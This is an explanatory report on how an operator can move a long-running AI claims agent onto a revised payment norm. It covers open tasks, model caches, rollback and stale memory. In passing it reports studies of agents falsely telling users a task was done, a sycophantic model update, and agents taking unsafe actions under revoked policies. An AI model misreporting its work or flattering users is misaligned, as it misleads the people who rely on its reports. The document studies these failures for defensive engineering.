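One reason to train a norm into a model is to save space in the prompt. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that the policies in assistants' prompts are about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). A typical question has 50 to 200 tokens.

Complicated policies are also difficult to follow from a prompt. The researchers wrote policies as decision trees about pictures of simple objects. The model might have to check for anything cyan, then for anything small, and so on until it reached a numbered answer. With the policy in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 98% of questions correctly when the tree had two levels and 90% when it had six. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 13%. Both models date from 2025, so the figures are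 a poor guide to current accuracy, but they show how quickly accuracy can fall as a policy gains conditions. The insurer's rule is only one sentence, which should help.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three stages. The model first learned to predict the text of the policies along with worked examples, then practiced on examples with written reasoning. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it tried many answers and was rewarded for correct ones. The best version answered 78% of the six-level text questions correctly without seeing the policy.

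Training on one policy can affect unrelated behavior. Before the training, the model correctly judged whether responses were harmful in 87% of cases on the WildGuardTest safety test. The researchers then trained separate versions on different sets of policies. Average accuracy fell to 76% with one form of their full method and to 68% with only the worked examples with reasoning.

Providers have similar problems on a larger scale. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their providers' own specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's Spec. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted feedback signals. OpenAI also says that different kinds of behavior, such as tone and safety limits, often require different training techniques, so a provider may need several to teach a broad revision.

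Tasks that are already open may not switch to a new model, however well trained it is. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, ChatGPT conversations moved to newer models, but a Managed Agents session stays on the model it started with. If the insurer were unhappy with the replacement model, it could return to the old one only until day 60.

### When an instruction contradicts training

Since training takes so long, operators may have to put a revised rule in the prompt of a model that learned the old one. Wang and colleagues tested this in an experiment called Policy Override, where they gave models that had learned one policy a different one in the prompt. For the picture questions, they kept the name of the learned policy but replaced its conditions with those of a randomly chosen new policy.

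In a second task, the model had to choose the right tool for a customer. The researchers had trained it on 24 rules about which version of each tool to use, then changed some of those rules. Under one revised rule, a customer with 250 credits or fewer would get version 1 of a tool that reads text in images. In both tasks, the researchers stated in the prompt that the rules had changed.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from one version of the fully trained model. The last column shows how Qwen2.5-VL-7B performed without this training.

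| Task | Learned rules, absent from prompt | Learned rules, repeated in prompt | Revised rules in prompt | Untrained model, revised rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture questions, policy in words | 65.85 | 35.15 | 48.70 | 13.15 |
| Picture questions, policy with sample images | 84.70 | 69.90 | 82.70 | 6.55 |
| Choice of tool | 85.85 | 70.75 | 66.98 | 20.75 |

The tool test had 106 questions. The trained model chose the right tool in 91 of them under the rules it had learned, but in only 71 with the revised rules in the prompt. The old rules may not explain the drop, because the model got only 75 right when the prompt contained the original rules, which didn't contradict its training. Reinforcement learning had trained it to answer without the policy in view, so the extra text may itself have caused errors. On the picture questions, the model did better with revised rules in the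 prompt than with the original ones.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers would have been correct under the old policy. An operator would need this figure to tell whether its agent was returning to the old norm or making other mistakes.

The experiment shows that learning one policy need not prevent a model from following another. The fully trained model did far better on the revised rules than the untrained one, probably because it had learned how such policies work. But a version trained only to match questions with answers, without written reasoning, scored 5% on the revised policy stated in words, below the untrained model's 13%.

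These results come from one small model and arbitrary rules about colored shapes and tool versions. A provider's training instills much broader habits, and a larger model may handle conflicting instructions differently. The insurer's old payment rule was only in the model's prompt, never in its weights. Still, a model trained to be helpful may be inclined to reassure a customer whose kitchen is flooded by promising a quick payment.

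### Blocking the payment but not the promise

On day 14, the insurer sets its payment service to reject any payment without a person's approval. This check applies to all 400 open claims at once, whichever model or prompt the agent is using, and the insurer can turn it off just as quickly. The check also holds back payments the agent has already promised to 30 customers, so the staff who approve payments need to be ready that morning.

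But the agent can make a promise without using the payment service, just by writing "We'll pay you $300 by Friday." If the insurer adds the check and leaves the prompts alone, the agent may continue to make offers that it can no longer carry out, and more than 30 customers could be left waiting for promised money. Those customers would be worse off than before, when the agent could at least pay what it had promised.

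The insurer therefore has to change the instructions as well. It can put the revised rule in the system prompt for new claims and add a message to open claims, ideally just before the check begins. Old notes in the shared memory may still contradict that message, so the insurer can't rely on it alone.

If the agent contacts customers through a messaging tool, the insurer could require a person to confirm each message before it goes out. If the agent's replies appear directly in a chat window, the insurer would have to hold them for review in its own software. Either way, reading every message from 400 claims would take a lot of staff time.

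A filter could reduce the work by holding only messages that seem to promise money. A filter that looked for words such as "pay" and "refund" would hold harmless messages about how payments work but miss "Don't worry, you won't be out of pocket." The insurer could start by having staff read every message, then use the promises they find to test the filter before relying on it.

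## Deciding what happens to tasks already under way

An update can change how an agent interprets its records, even if nobody edits them. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that checks transactions for fraud. One of its tools scores transactions from 0 to 10 and gives a suspicious one an 8. Before the agent passes this result to the model, the company replaces the tool with a more precise version that scores from 0 to 100. The model then reads the old 8 alongside the new tool's description, takes it to mean 8 out of 100, and lets the transaction through. The agent doesn't crash or show a warning, so the company may never notice.

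Other updates can cause the same silent reinterpretation. If a company removes a tool, the agent may ignore the tool's old results or invent a meaning for them. The agent may also mistake an approval granted under one policy for an approval under another. On day 10, the insurer's agent might have written "payment approved" in a claim after checking for itself that the amount was small. From day 14, approval means that a person has agreed. If the agent applies the new meaning to its old note, it may tell the customer that the money is on its way, and the payment service will then reject the payment.

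The insurer could reduce this risk by having the agent record what each entry means, such as "8 out of 10" or "approved by the agent, without a person". But the insurer can't anticipate every change, so it also has to decide whether and how each open claim should move to the revised norm.

### Four options for an open task

In the table below, a version is the whole bundle of model, prompt, tools and code.

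| Option | A claim opened on day 10 | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish on the old version | Ends under the superseded norm, by day 52 at the latest | Another few weeks of the old norm's risks | The claim outlasts the old version |
| Switch at a checkpoint | Changes version at a natural break, such as the arrival of the surveyor's report | Designing the handover | The handover omits something, or the break comes too late |
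| Interrupt and continue | Follows the revised norm from day 14, with its old history in view | Testing on half-finished claims | The agent misreads its history |
| Cancel, undo and restart | Begins again under the revised norm | Repeated work for staff and customer | The agent repeats an action or can't reverse one |

An operator can choose different options for different tasks. Much of the practical advice comes from Restate, Temporal and Platformatic, three companies that make software for running applications. Their accounts are useful for understanding how the options work, but each company describes a problem that its own products address.

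### Finishing on the old version

Restate advises operators never to alter a version after deploying it, to pin every task, and to drain the old version. The fraud agent would then have read its 8 next to the original description. Under the "Pinned" setting described in Temporal's *Worker Versioning*, the software notifies the operator when the last task on the old version has closed, so the operator can shut that version down.

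A closed task may leave unfinished work, such as a payment request that another system is still processing. *AiFlow* (Zhang, 2026) suggests that, before shutting down an old version, its owner obtain evidence of how each call ended and whether it released any work it had registered. The insurer would therefore check for unfinished payments as well as open claims.

Keeping an old version can be cheap, because some cloud platforms charge nothing for stored code until a task uses it, although van Dongen and Guardiani acknowledge that the code still needs security patches. On reserved servers, every extra version takes up capacity. The insurer can store its own code indefinitely, but its provider will still retire the model on day 60.

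Platformatic's *Stop Pinning Everything* argues that pinning every task is wasteful. A company may release a bug fix that never reaches the tasks already running, which are often the ones that need it most. Platformatic calls the chance that such a task will hit the bug "forgone-fix exposure". Instead of pinning every task, it proposes scoring each one on two risks. Backward risk is the risk that the new version can't process the task's recorded history. Forward risk is the risk that the task's remaining steps will run into changed code, and Platformatic estimates it from the paths of earlier tasks.

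In its example, a program for handling orders charges the customer, waits a day, sends a notice and archives the order. The new version can archive an order only if the charge step recorded a promotional code, as it did in 56.7% of past orders. Two of the four open orders have a code and can move to the new version. One has passed the charge step without a code, so it stays on the old version. The fourth hasn't reached the charge step and has a 43% chance of not getting a code, so a person reviews it.

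Platformatic reports that its method never approved an unsafe move in 64,920 synthetic verdicts, or in another 18,160 based on real programs that the company had translated by hand. The method held back some tasks that could have moved safely. The company has not yet tested it on records from real deployments. The method also looks for technical failures, such as a missing field, more than for changes in meaning. A fraud score of 8 is a valid number on both scales, so a check of the recorded data would probably miss the change in what it means.

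### Switching at a checkpoint

Some tasks have natural breaks where a new version can take over. In Temporal's software, a long task can use a feature called Continue-as-New to end its current run and start another with a fresh history, passing on only the information it needs. Developers normally use this to keep the history from growing too large. The new run stays on the old version by default, but Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* describes an option, still in public preview, that starts it on the new version. Temporal recommends this option for AI agents that run for weeks.

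The developer has to choose the breaks and decide what to pass on. When the operator deploys a new version, Temporal's server notifies each running task, which can then change over at its next break. For the insurer, a good break would be when the surveyor's report arrives, just before the agent decides what to offer. The agent would pass on the customer's details, the report and any offers it had already made.

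A sleeping task doesn't get the notification until it next does something. A claim waiting three weeks for a surveyor stays on the old version all that time unless the insurer wakes it. The new version must also accept the information that the old one passes on, or the new run may fail at its first step. It is more worrying if the handover is in the right format but leaves something out. If the old version passed on the amount of a claim but not that it had flagged the invoice as a possible forgery, the new version would have no reason to hold back the payment.

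Temporal advises against this approach for compliance audits, which need their full history. An insurance claim has features of both cases, because the agent sleeps for weeks and an auditor may later want to see every step. The insurer could keep the complete record in its claims system and pass only a summary to the new run.

Software frameworks for building agents also differ in what they do when a paused task resumes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) compares the documentation of three of them. CrewAI skips completed work, and LangGraph reuses the stored results of completed tasks. LlamaIndex Workflows reruns the code that came before the pause. If that code emailed an offer to a customer, the customer could get the offer twice. A developer who moves an agent from one framework to another gets no warning of this difference.

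### Interrupting and continuing

An operator can stop the agent without waiting for a break in the task, give it the revised norm and let it continue. This is the fastest way to apply the revised norm without losing the task's progress, so it suits an urgent correction. How much the operator can change in an open session depends on the platform.

Temporal's Auto-Upgrade setting automatically moves running tasks to new code when developers deploy it. To resume a task, Temporal reruns the program from the start and fills in the recorded results of completed steps. The new code therefore has to make the same decisions as the old code up to the point the task has reached. Developers ensure this with patches, which are branches in the code that keep old tasks on the old path.

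van Dongen and Guardiani argue that patches work poorly for agents. A conventional program has known points where a developer can add a branch, but an agent's model decides the next step in its own reasoning. A developer can patch the code that reads the fraud score, but not the model's judgment that 8 is low.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) provides some evidence of how quickly agents adapt. Researchers interrupted agents that were navigating websites and changed their requests. The success rate rose steeply over about the first 10 actions after the interruption, then leveled off. When users withdrew part of a request, agents that never received the update did comparatively well, and the update mainly helped agents finish sooner.

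These agents were following a new request, not a revised norm, so the number may not apply here. Still, an agent that hasn't adapted after about 10 actions may not adapt later. The insurer could have someone check the first 10 actions on each interrupted claim, which might take two weeks on a slow claim.

### When the cached state is older than the model

An operator that runs its own model can also update the weights while a session is open, which creates a problem that isn't visible in the transcript. As a language model reads the session's history, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them to write later tokens. The serving software stores them in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole history again for every new token. If the operator changes the weights but keeps the cache, the new weights use keys and values computed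 by the old ones, and the next tokens come from a mixture of two versions that nobody has tested.

The simple remedy is to have the updated model process the entire history again, but this takes longer as histories and the number of sessions grow. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveLoRA*, developed a faster method for one kind of update. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. LiveLoRA puts adapters only in the model's final block, the last of its processing layers. The key for each token is then

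k = R(Wu + b + sBAu)

where u is the input to the final block, W and b belong to the original model, A and B are the adapter's weights, s is a fixed scale and R encodes the token's position. An update changes only B. LiveLoRA stores Wu + b and Au for every token, so it can calculate the new keys without running the earlier blocks again. It handles the values in the same way, except that they have no R.

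For a single session of about 32,700 tokens, an update took a median of 18 milliseconds, compared with 919 milliseconds for reprocessing the history. With 32 sessions of about 8,000 tokens each, the method was 69 times faster on average. When the time spent writing text is included, the saving falls to 16% with updates every 32 tokens and 4% with updates every 128.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on one model with 3 billion parameters, using artificial updates. They didn't measure whether adapters restricted this way can teach a model anything useful. The insurer doesn't have the problem of an inconsistent cache, because it can't change its provider's weights, and a replacement model would read each claim's history from the start. Even a consistent cache would leave the old norm in a claim, since the agent's offer from day 10 would still be in the text.

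### Canceling, undoing and restarting

Restarting gives the agent a clean history, so it has nothing to misread. The operator stops the task, lists what the agent has changed outside its own records, reverses what it can and starts again from the original request. If the task is an insurance claim, the customer may have to answer the same questions twice, and the insurer may have to explain why an offer was withdrawn.

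Temporal's *Recover pinned Workflows after a bad rollout* sets out a similar procedure for tasks on a faulty version. The operator first stops sending new tasks to that version and finds the affected tasks. The operator then checks whether each one is still running, whether it can safely run again from the start, and whether its internal state is corrupted. Only the team that designed a task can say whether it is safe to repeat, so that team needs to document this in advance. Temporal says that corruption is difficult to detect at scale and that most teams make cautious assumptions about a whole batch.

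The command for restarting closed tasks is dangerous to run twice because the second run ends the restarted tasks and starts them over. If a restarted task had already sent a payment, it could send it again. Temporal advises running the command exactly once for each batch, after every task on the faulty version has closed.

One protection is an idempotency key, a unique label on a request that lets the receiving service recognize and ignore repeats. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) cites the LIMBO study, in which these keys cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. LIMBO also proves that checking before a retry can't rule out duplicates if a request may take effect after an unlimited delay. The agent may look for a payment, find none and send another while the first is still on its way. The insurer should therefore give each payment a key that stays the same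 after a restart.

Even with such keys, a restart can't reverse everything. If a customer has already thrown away a damaged carpet because the agent told them to, correcting that advice won't let the surveyor inspect it.

### When older theory lets a running case move

Researchers studied these choices long before language models, in systems that guide office work through a fixed sequence of steps. *Workflow Evolution* (Casati, Ceri, Pernici and Pozzi, 1998) classifies the policies a company can apply to cases already under way when it changes a process, and gives formal criteria for which cases can move to the new version.

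Rinderle, Reichert and Dadam (2003), in *Supporting Workflow Schema Evolution By Efficient Compliance Checks*, allow a running case to move to a new process if its history could also have arisen under that process. Each activity that has started must also have read the data it would have read under the new process, and each finished activity must have written the data it would have written.

This test is too strict for processes that repeat if it is applied to the full history. The researchers give the example of medical treatment in cycles that last months or years. If a new drug becomes available, no current patient will have received it in earlier cycles, so none could switch to the new treatment. The researchers solve this by ignoring all rounds of a loop except the current one or, if the loop has ended, the last one.

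Suppose the insurer handled claims through a fixed process, and the new process required a person to approve every promise before it was made. A claim with no promises could move to the new process on day 14, since its history would fit either one. The claims of the 30 customers with unpaid promises could not move, because each already includes a promise that no person approved. The insurer would have to deal with those promises separately.

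The criterion is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps. Without a fixed process, almost any order of steps could have arisen under either norm, so checking the order alone would rule out few tasks. The condition on data would catch the fraud score, because the new tool wouldn't have returned an 8. But a new model would rarely write exactly the same notes and letters as the old one, so a strict reading would prevent almost every task from moving.

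Current software hasn't solved this problem either. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* surveys systems that save, restore or replay histories and finds that none defines which changes to the program are allowed while a task is running. As a practical substitute, the insurer could check only the actions the revised norm covers. It would search each claim for promises and payments and ignore differences in how the agent worded its notes.

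Other researchers have studied when it is safe to replace part of a running system. The traditional method is to shut the whole system down, but *Change Is the Only Constant* (2022) notes that this is disruptive and can take too long for large systems. In *The evolving philosophers problem*, Kramer and Magee (1990) proposed a general model for changing a system while it runs. Their model requires the affected part to be quiescent first, meaning that it has no work in progress and no other part has started work that will need it.

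Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues (2007), in *Tranquility*, found this too strict because waiting for such a state significantly disrupts the application. They proposed tranquillity, a weaker condition that is easier to reach.

A claims agent is often idle, but it is rarely quiescent, because other people are still relying on it. While it waits for a surveyor's report, the surveyor is working on its request, and the customer may be getting quotes for a repair it suggested. An engineer can trace which parts of an ordinary program depend on which. But an agent may decide halfway through a claim to contact a builder or ask another agent for help, so nobody can list its dependencies in advance. The insurer can choose a quiet moment for the switch, but it can't wait until nobody depends on the agent.

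### How much of the work to undo

Restarting a task discards useful work along with the mistakes. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, look for a way to undo only as much as necessary. They sort an agent's actions into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example from a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading the policy |
| Reversible | Has an exact reverse | Saving a draft letter |
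| Compensable | Has no exact reverse, but a later action can make up for it | Sending an offer, then a correction |
| Irreversible | Nothing can make up for it at an acceptable cost | A payment that has settled |

Their main argument is that an agent's ability to adapt depends on what it has already done, however capable its model is, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. An operator can make later changes easier by giving the agent tools with an undo function or by leaving irreversible steps until last. For example, the insurer could have its agent collect all the documents before sending any offer.

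When a user changes a request, the Revision Absorber algorithm looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for what came after, and replans the rest. A short proof shows that this is the most efficient point to return to. Going back less far would leave a conflict in place, and going back further would discard more work and require more corrections.

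In a claim, this could undo too much. Suppose the agent promised a customer $300 without approval and then booked a plumber. The algorithm would cancel the booking too, because it came after the promise, even though the revised norm doesn't forbid it.

The researchers tested the algorithm on StreamBench, a set of three tasks with 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. They ran 1,008 trials with DeepSeek-V3, divided equally among seven ways of responding to a change. The tools were simulated, so no real emails or payments went out. Another copy of DeepSeek scored each result from 1 to 5 on how well it met the changed request.

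| Response to the change | Quality | Steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Know about the change from the start (an ideal for comparison) | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Return to a checkpoint | 2.96 | 3.35 |
| Return to the first action without an exact reverse, whether or not it conflicts | 2.90 | 0.74 |
| Continue with the new request, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
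| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

The Absorber discarded far fewer steps than a restart, and the difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance. But the experiment's timing favored the Absorber, because each change arrived right after the first action it contradicted, which usually left only one step to undo. The Absorber also used about 17% more tokens than a restart, so preserving the work didn't make the model cheaper to run.

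The results varied with the kind of change. When the user added a requirement, continuing scored 3.63, slightly better than the Absorber's 3.60. When the user imposed a restriction, such as a lower budget, continuing scored 1.92, compared with 2.72 for the Absorber and 2.93 for a restart. The insurer's approval rule is also a restriction, so these results suggest that adding a message to an open claim may not be enough if the agent has already acted against the revised norm.

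The Absorber performed worse with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the change (2.08), while a restart scored 2.48. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the method needs an agent that can plan well after going back. Operators should therefore test the method on their own models before relying on it.

They also report 29,310 runs with a simulated model. These show how the algorithm behaves, but say little about how well an agent would do the work. In one set, the researchers changed the request after the agent had finished all its hard-to-reverse actions. The Absorber then discarded an average of 2.1 steps and a restart 7.67, a much smaller gap than in the main experiment. (The paper's stated total of 30,561 runs is 281 fewer than the sum of its parts.)

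The benchmark measures how well an agent satisfies a user who has changed their mind, so ignoring the change is always a mistake. But whoever revises a norm can exempt tasks already under way. The operator still has to judge whether moving a task to the revised norm is worth it.

### A decision rule for the insurer's longer claims

The 250 claims that end by day 28 have at most two weeks left. The insurer's harder decision concerns the other 150, which have between 15 and 42 days left. For each one, it can compare the expected cost of leaving the claim under the superseded norm with the cost of moving it:

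expected cost = daily chance of a loss × days left × size of the loss

The insurer estimates that an open claim under the old norm has a 0.4% chance each day of causing a loss, for example because the agent promises money the customer isn't entitled to. Moving a claim to the revised norm costs $60, because an employee has to read its history, correct misleading notes and give the agent the new norm. The claim can stay on the old model, since all 150 claims will end before day 60.

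For a claim with 20 days left and a possible loss of $500, the expected cost is 0.004 × 20 × $500 = $40. This is less than the $60 review, so the claim finishes under the old norm. The payment service now blocks unapproved payments on every claim, so the insurer would have to exempt this one. If the possible loss were $5,000, the expected cost would be $400, so the claim should switch to the revised norm.

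The point at which switching becomes worthwhile depends on how long the claim will last:

| Days left | Switch if the possible loss is more than |
|---|---|
| 15 | $1,000 |
| 20 | $750 |
| 30 | $500 |
| 42 | $357 |

Suppose all 150 claims have 20 days left, and that 130 could each lead to a $500 loss and the other 20 to a $5,000 loss each. Leaving them all under the old norm would cost an expected $13,200, while reviewing them all would cost $9,000. Following the rule would cost $6,400, with $5,200 in expected losses on the smaller claims and $1,200 to review the larger ones.

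The result is sensitive to the daily chance of a loss, which the insurer can only estimate. Above 0.6%, the $500 claims should switch too. Over 20 days, 150 claims would produce about 12 losses at 0.4% and 18 at 0.6%. The insurer should therefore count losses from the start and repeat the calculation if they come faster than expected.

The rule also assumes that a review removes all the risk and creates no new risk. But the employee may miss a misleading note, or the agent may misread its history after the switch. A 5% chance of a $500 mistake during the move would raise the expected cost of switching from $60 to $85.

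All 150 claims share a model and a prompt, so one misunderstanding could affect many of them in the same week. Multiplying the chance of a loss by the number of claims ignores this, because it treats the losses as independent. An insurer that could absorb 12 scattered losses might still struggle with 100 at once, which would be a reason to move more claims than the rule suggests.

The rule counts only the insurer's own losses. A builder might start work because the agent promised to pay, then lose $2,000 when the insurer refuses. Adding that loss to a $500 claim with 20 days left raises the expected cost from $40 to $200, so the claim should switch. The insurer has little financial reason to count such losses unless the builder can make it cover them, so it has to choose to do so.

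The rule also treats customers unequally. Someone with a small claim could still get an immediate promise, while someone with a large claim would have to wait for a person to review it. Two customers with the same damage could also be treated differently because one claim has 20 days left and the other has 40. The insurer could avoid the second problem by using one threshold for all 150 claims, but some reviews would then be unnecessary. If a supervisor had required human approval for every payment, the insurer couldn't use the rule at all, because saving $20 on a review wouldn't justify breaking the law.

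## Removing superseded norms from persistent memory

All of the insurer's 400 open claims will end by day 56, but the agent's 6,000 notes do not expire. On day 100, an agent with a new model and a corrected prompt may still retrieve a note from day 5 that recommends promising a payment at once. The insurer therefore has to clean up the shared memory as well as the claims.

### How an old norm survives in notes

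The rule about small payments may appear in memory in five forms, and only the first looks like a rule.

| Form | Example from the claims agent's memory | Why a search may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | "Small payments don't need approval." | It is the easiest to find |
| Learned procedure | A saved checklist for burst pipes that includes offering a payment | The rule is one step among many |
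| Past example | "Offered $300 on the first call. Customer was relieved." | It reads as a record of events |
| User preference | "She wants to know right away what she'll get." | It is a true fact about the customer |
| Recorded permission | "The claims manager said I can settle small losses myself." | It was valid when the agent wrote it |

Past examples can influence an agent even when it has the current instructions. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail tool, then changed one detail of the tool without announcing it, such as the name of the field for a meeting's participants. With complete documentation, agents new to the task succeeded in 88–100% of cases, but agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26–49%. The agents with outdated experience often copied their earlier request even though the tool's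 description listed the new field. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done.

The problem appeared whether the experience was in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script. It also got worse with practice. Success fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. The tests involved changes to tools, not norms, so these percentages don't apply to the insurer. But the insurer's agent may have hundreds of examples of quick promises that ended well, and it gets no error message when it makes another.

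*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agents had stored in memory and found that one, Hermes, kept outdated values after a revision in 27–47% of cases. The other, OpenJarvis, preserved the restrictions on only 4–11% of the limited proposals it stored. A manager's permission to settle small water claims "until Friday" could therefore become permission to settle any small claim, with no end date.

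Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) ran the most relevant test for norms in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*. They gave memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and let an agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one scenario, the revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. Two of the five systems returned both policies, Graphiti by default and mem0 only with a non-default setting. These two systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario, perhaps because the revoked policies tended to have more absolute wording. Across nine models, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%.

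In those trials, the researchers had explicitly marked the old policy as revoked. When they described the change in ordinary text instead, mem0, langmem and cognee stored both policies and never recorded that one had replaced the other. The insurer can't assume that its memory system will retire the old rule just because someone tells the agent about the new one.

### Listing and labeling the notes

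The cleanup has six steps. The insurer lists its notes, labels each one with its source and the norm version in force, and separates facts from norms. It then decides whether to keep, rewrite, expire or delete each note, rebuilds the search index, and tests what the agent retrieves.

The list has to include copies. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) points out that some memory systems store the same information as raw conversation, extracted facts and compressed notes, so deleting one copy leaves the others. *PLACEMEM* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that stored an outdated refund policy. Correcting the stored policy doesn't correct the summaries or caches the software built from it. The insurer should therefore check customer profiles, saved procedures and summaries as well as the notes.

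Finding every relevant note is difficult. Many memory systems convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the notes whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This works better for notes about a subject than for some notes about how to behave. According to *Decision Context* (2026), a formatting rule such as "include USD" is not similar in this way to the queries it applies to. A search for "approval of small payments" may likewise miss the note "Reassure upset customers with a quick offer".

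*MemCut* (2026) tested a related problem with 456 secrets that left trails of evidence in agents' memories. After the researchers deleted the messages that disclosed a secret, a language model chose ten of twenty search results to delete as well. A model reading what remained could still recover 39–76% of the secrets, mainly because the search results didn't include enough of the evidence. The insurer has only 6,000 notes, so it can avoid some of this problem by having a model read every note, in addition to searching for words such as "promise" and "approve".

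Each label should record who supplied the information, when the agent wrote the note, which norm version applied, and which other notes the agent drew on. The date alone won't always show the version, because a claim that finishes under the old norm can produce an old-norm note on day 40. If the version is unknown, the label should say so. Shen and colleagues built a filter that originally used the order of search results to guess which of two conflicting policies was older. On a system that supplied no dates, the filter hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

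Labels are more useful to software than to the model. When Xu and colleagues recorded the tool's version in a memory file, the loss from outdated experience fell only from 27 to 20 percentage points. Shen and colleagues found that telling agents to disregard superseded facts reduced unsafe actions only from 43% to 37%. The agents saw the text of both policies but not which one was revoked, so they had to guess. When software removed the policies marked as revoked before the agents read anything, the agents took no unsafe actions in 1,620 trials.

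The insurer can use the same kind of filter to withhold old-norm notes from every claim handled under the revised norm, while keeping them available for claims it lets finish under the old norm.

### Sorting facts from norms

One note can contain both facts and a norm. Suppose the agent wrote, "Kitchen flooded, two small children at home, so I promised $300 right away." The flood and the children are facts that may still matter. The word "so" implies the norm, which is that a family's distress is sufficient reason for a promise.

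*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) proposes rules for this kind of sorting. An agent should store standing preferences, stable facts and constraints from an authorized source. It should treat an instruction meant for one session as temporary, and check a dated or second-hand claim about policy against an authoritative source. Under these rules, the agent should have checked the insurer's current policy each time instead of storing "small payments don't need approval" as a permanent fact.

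| Decision | Original note | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | "The ceiling is still damp." | Leaves it unchanged |
| Rewrite | "Two small children, so I promised $300 right away." | Keeps the facts and records that no person approved the promise |
| Expire | A checklist that claims under the old norm still use | Blocks it for other claims and withdraws it after day 56 |
| Delete | A duplicate of "Small payments don't need approval." | Removes it from the searchable memory |

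It is better for the insurer to state the new rule once in the prompt and have saved procedures refer to it. If it replaces every old rule with a copy of the new one, it will have to find all those copies at the next revision. *Decision Context* reports that agents are more likely to follow notes written as directives, but that a model given the reason for a directive sometimes decides to override it. "Get a person's approval before promising any payment" may therefore work better than a paragraph about why the insurer changed the rule.

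### Rebuilding the index for a new model

Editing a note may leave its old embedding in the search index, so the insurer has to update the index too. The insurer is also replacing its model, so the new model will read notes written by the old one.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, studied the handover of memory between models with 48 synthetic histories. Each history had 160 questions with random codes as answers, so no model could know them from training. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered from four kinds of store: the full transcript, passages that software retrieved from it, notes written by a model, and a knowledge graph with fixed fields such as project, deadline and date. For the notes and the knowledge graph, each model used both its own store and the other model's.

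| Store | Llama, own store | Llama, inherited store | Qwen, own store | Qwen, inherited store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Knowledge graph | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Full transcript | 71.2% | Same store | 91.1% | Same store |
| Retrieved passages | 53.5% | Same store | 56.5% | Same store |

Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, but Qwen did 13 points worse with Llama's. The average effect of switching was close to zero, which would have hidden Qwen's loss. An operator should therefore test the specific switch it plans, from its old model to its new one.

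To find out where the errors came from, the researchers gave the models the stored item that contained the answer, then the original event. If the models did better with the stored item, that pointed to a failure of retrieval. Further improvement with the original event meant the stored version had lost information. The researchers attributed the remaining errors to reading.

| Source of error | Notes | Retrieved passages |
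|---|---|---|
| Writing the store | 46.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Retrieval | 3.6 points | 36.4 points |
| Reading | 8.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Total | 58.4 points | 45.0 points |

Most of the loss in notes came from information the writer had omitted or distorted, which rewriting the notes couldn't restore. When Qwen and Llama had only the existing notes to work from, neither produced notes that allowed 90% of the accuracy of fresh ones. With the original histories, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never did, because it ran out of output space. If the insurer's old notes don't show who approved a payment, the insurer will have to consult the claim file.

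Rewriting can also introduce errors. When Llama rewrote Qwen's notes in its own style, 46% of the rewrites lost exact identifiers. The insurer should automatically compare the claim numbers and amounts in every rewritten note with those in the original.

In a separate test, replacing the embedding model raised accuracy from 42.6% to 54.5% when the whole index was rebuilt, but only to 47.5% when half of it still used the old embeddings. The software gave no error because the old and new embeddings had the same length. If the insurer changes only the model that reads the notes, it can keep the embeddings of unchanged notes. If it also changes the embedding model, it should build a complete new index before switching to it.

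These results come from two small models tested on factual questions. The insurer also has a different aim, which is to keep the facts and remove the old norm. The knowledge graph preserved facts best, but it would probably preserve an outdated permission just as well.

### Testing what the agent retrieves

The insurer should test the cleaned memory with ordinary questions, such as "When will I get my money?", and inspect both the retrieved notes and the agent's reply. *Memory, Know Your PLACE* (2026) points out that an agent may answer correctly from the surrounding conversation even though obsolete information is still active in its memory. That agent could give the wrong answer in the next conversation.

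Conversely, an agent might correctly explain the approval rule when asked but still tell a customer to order a new carpet, because it assumes the payment will go through. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) considers responses of this kind, which depend on outdated information without mentioning it. Testers should therefore sometimes ask the agent for a plan or recommendation without mentioning approval.

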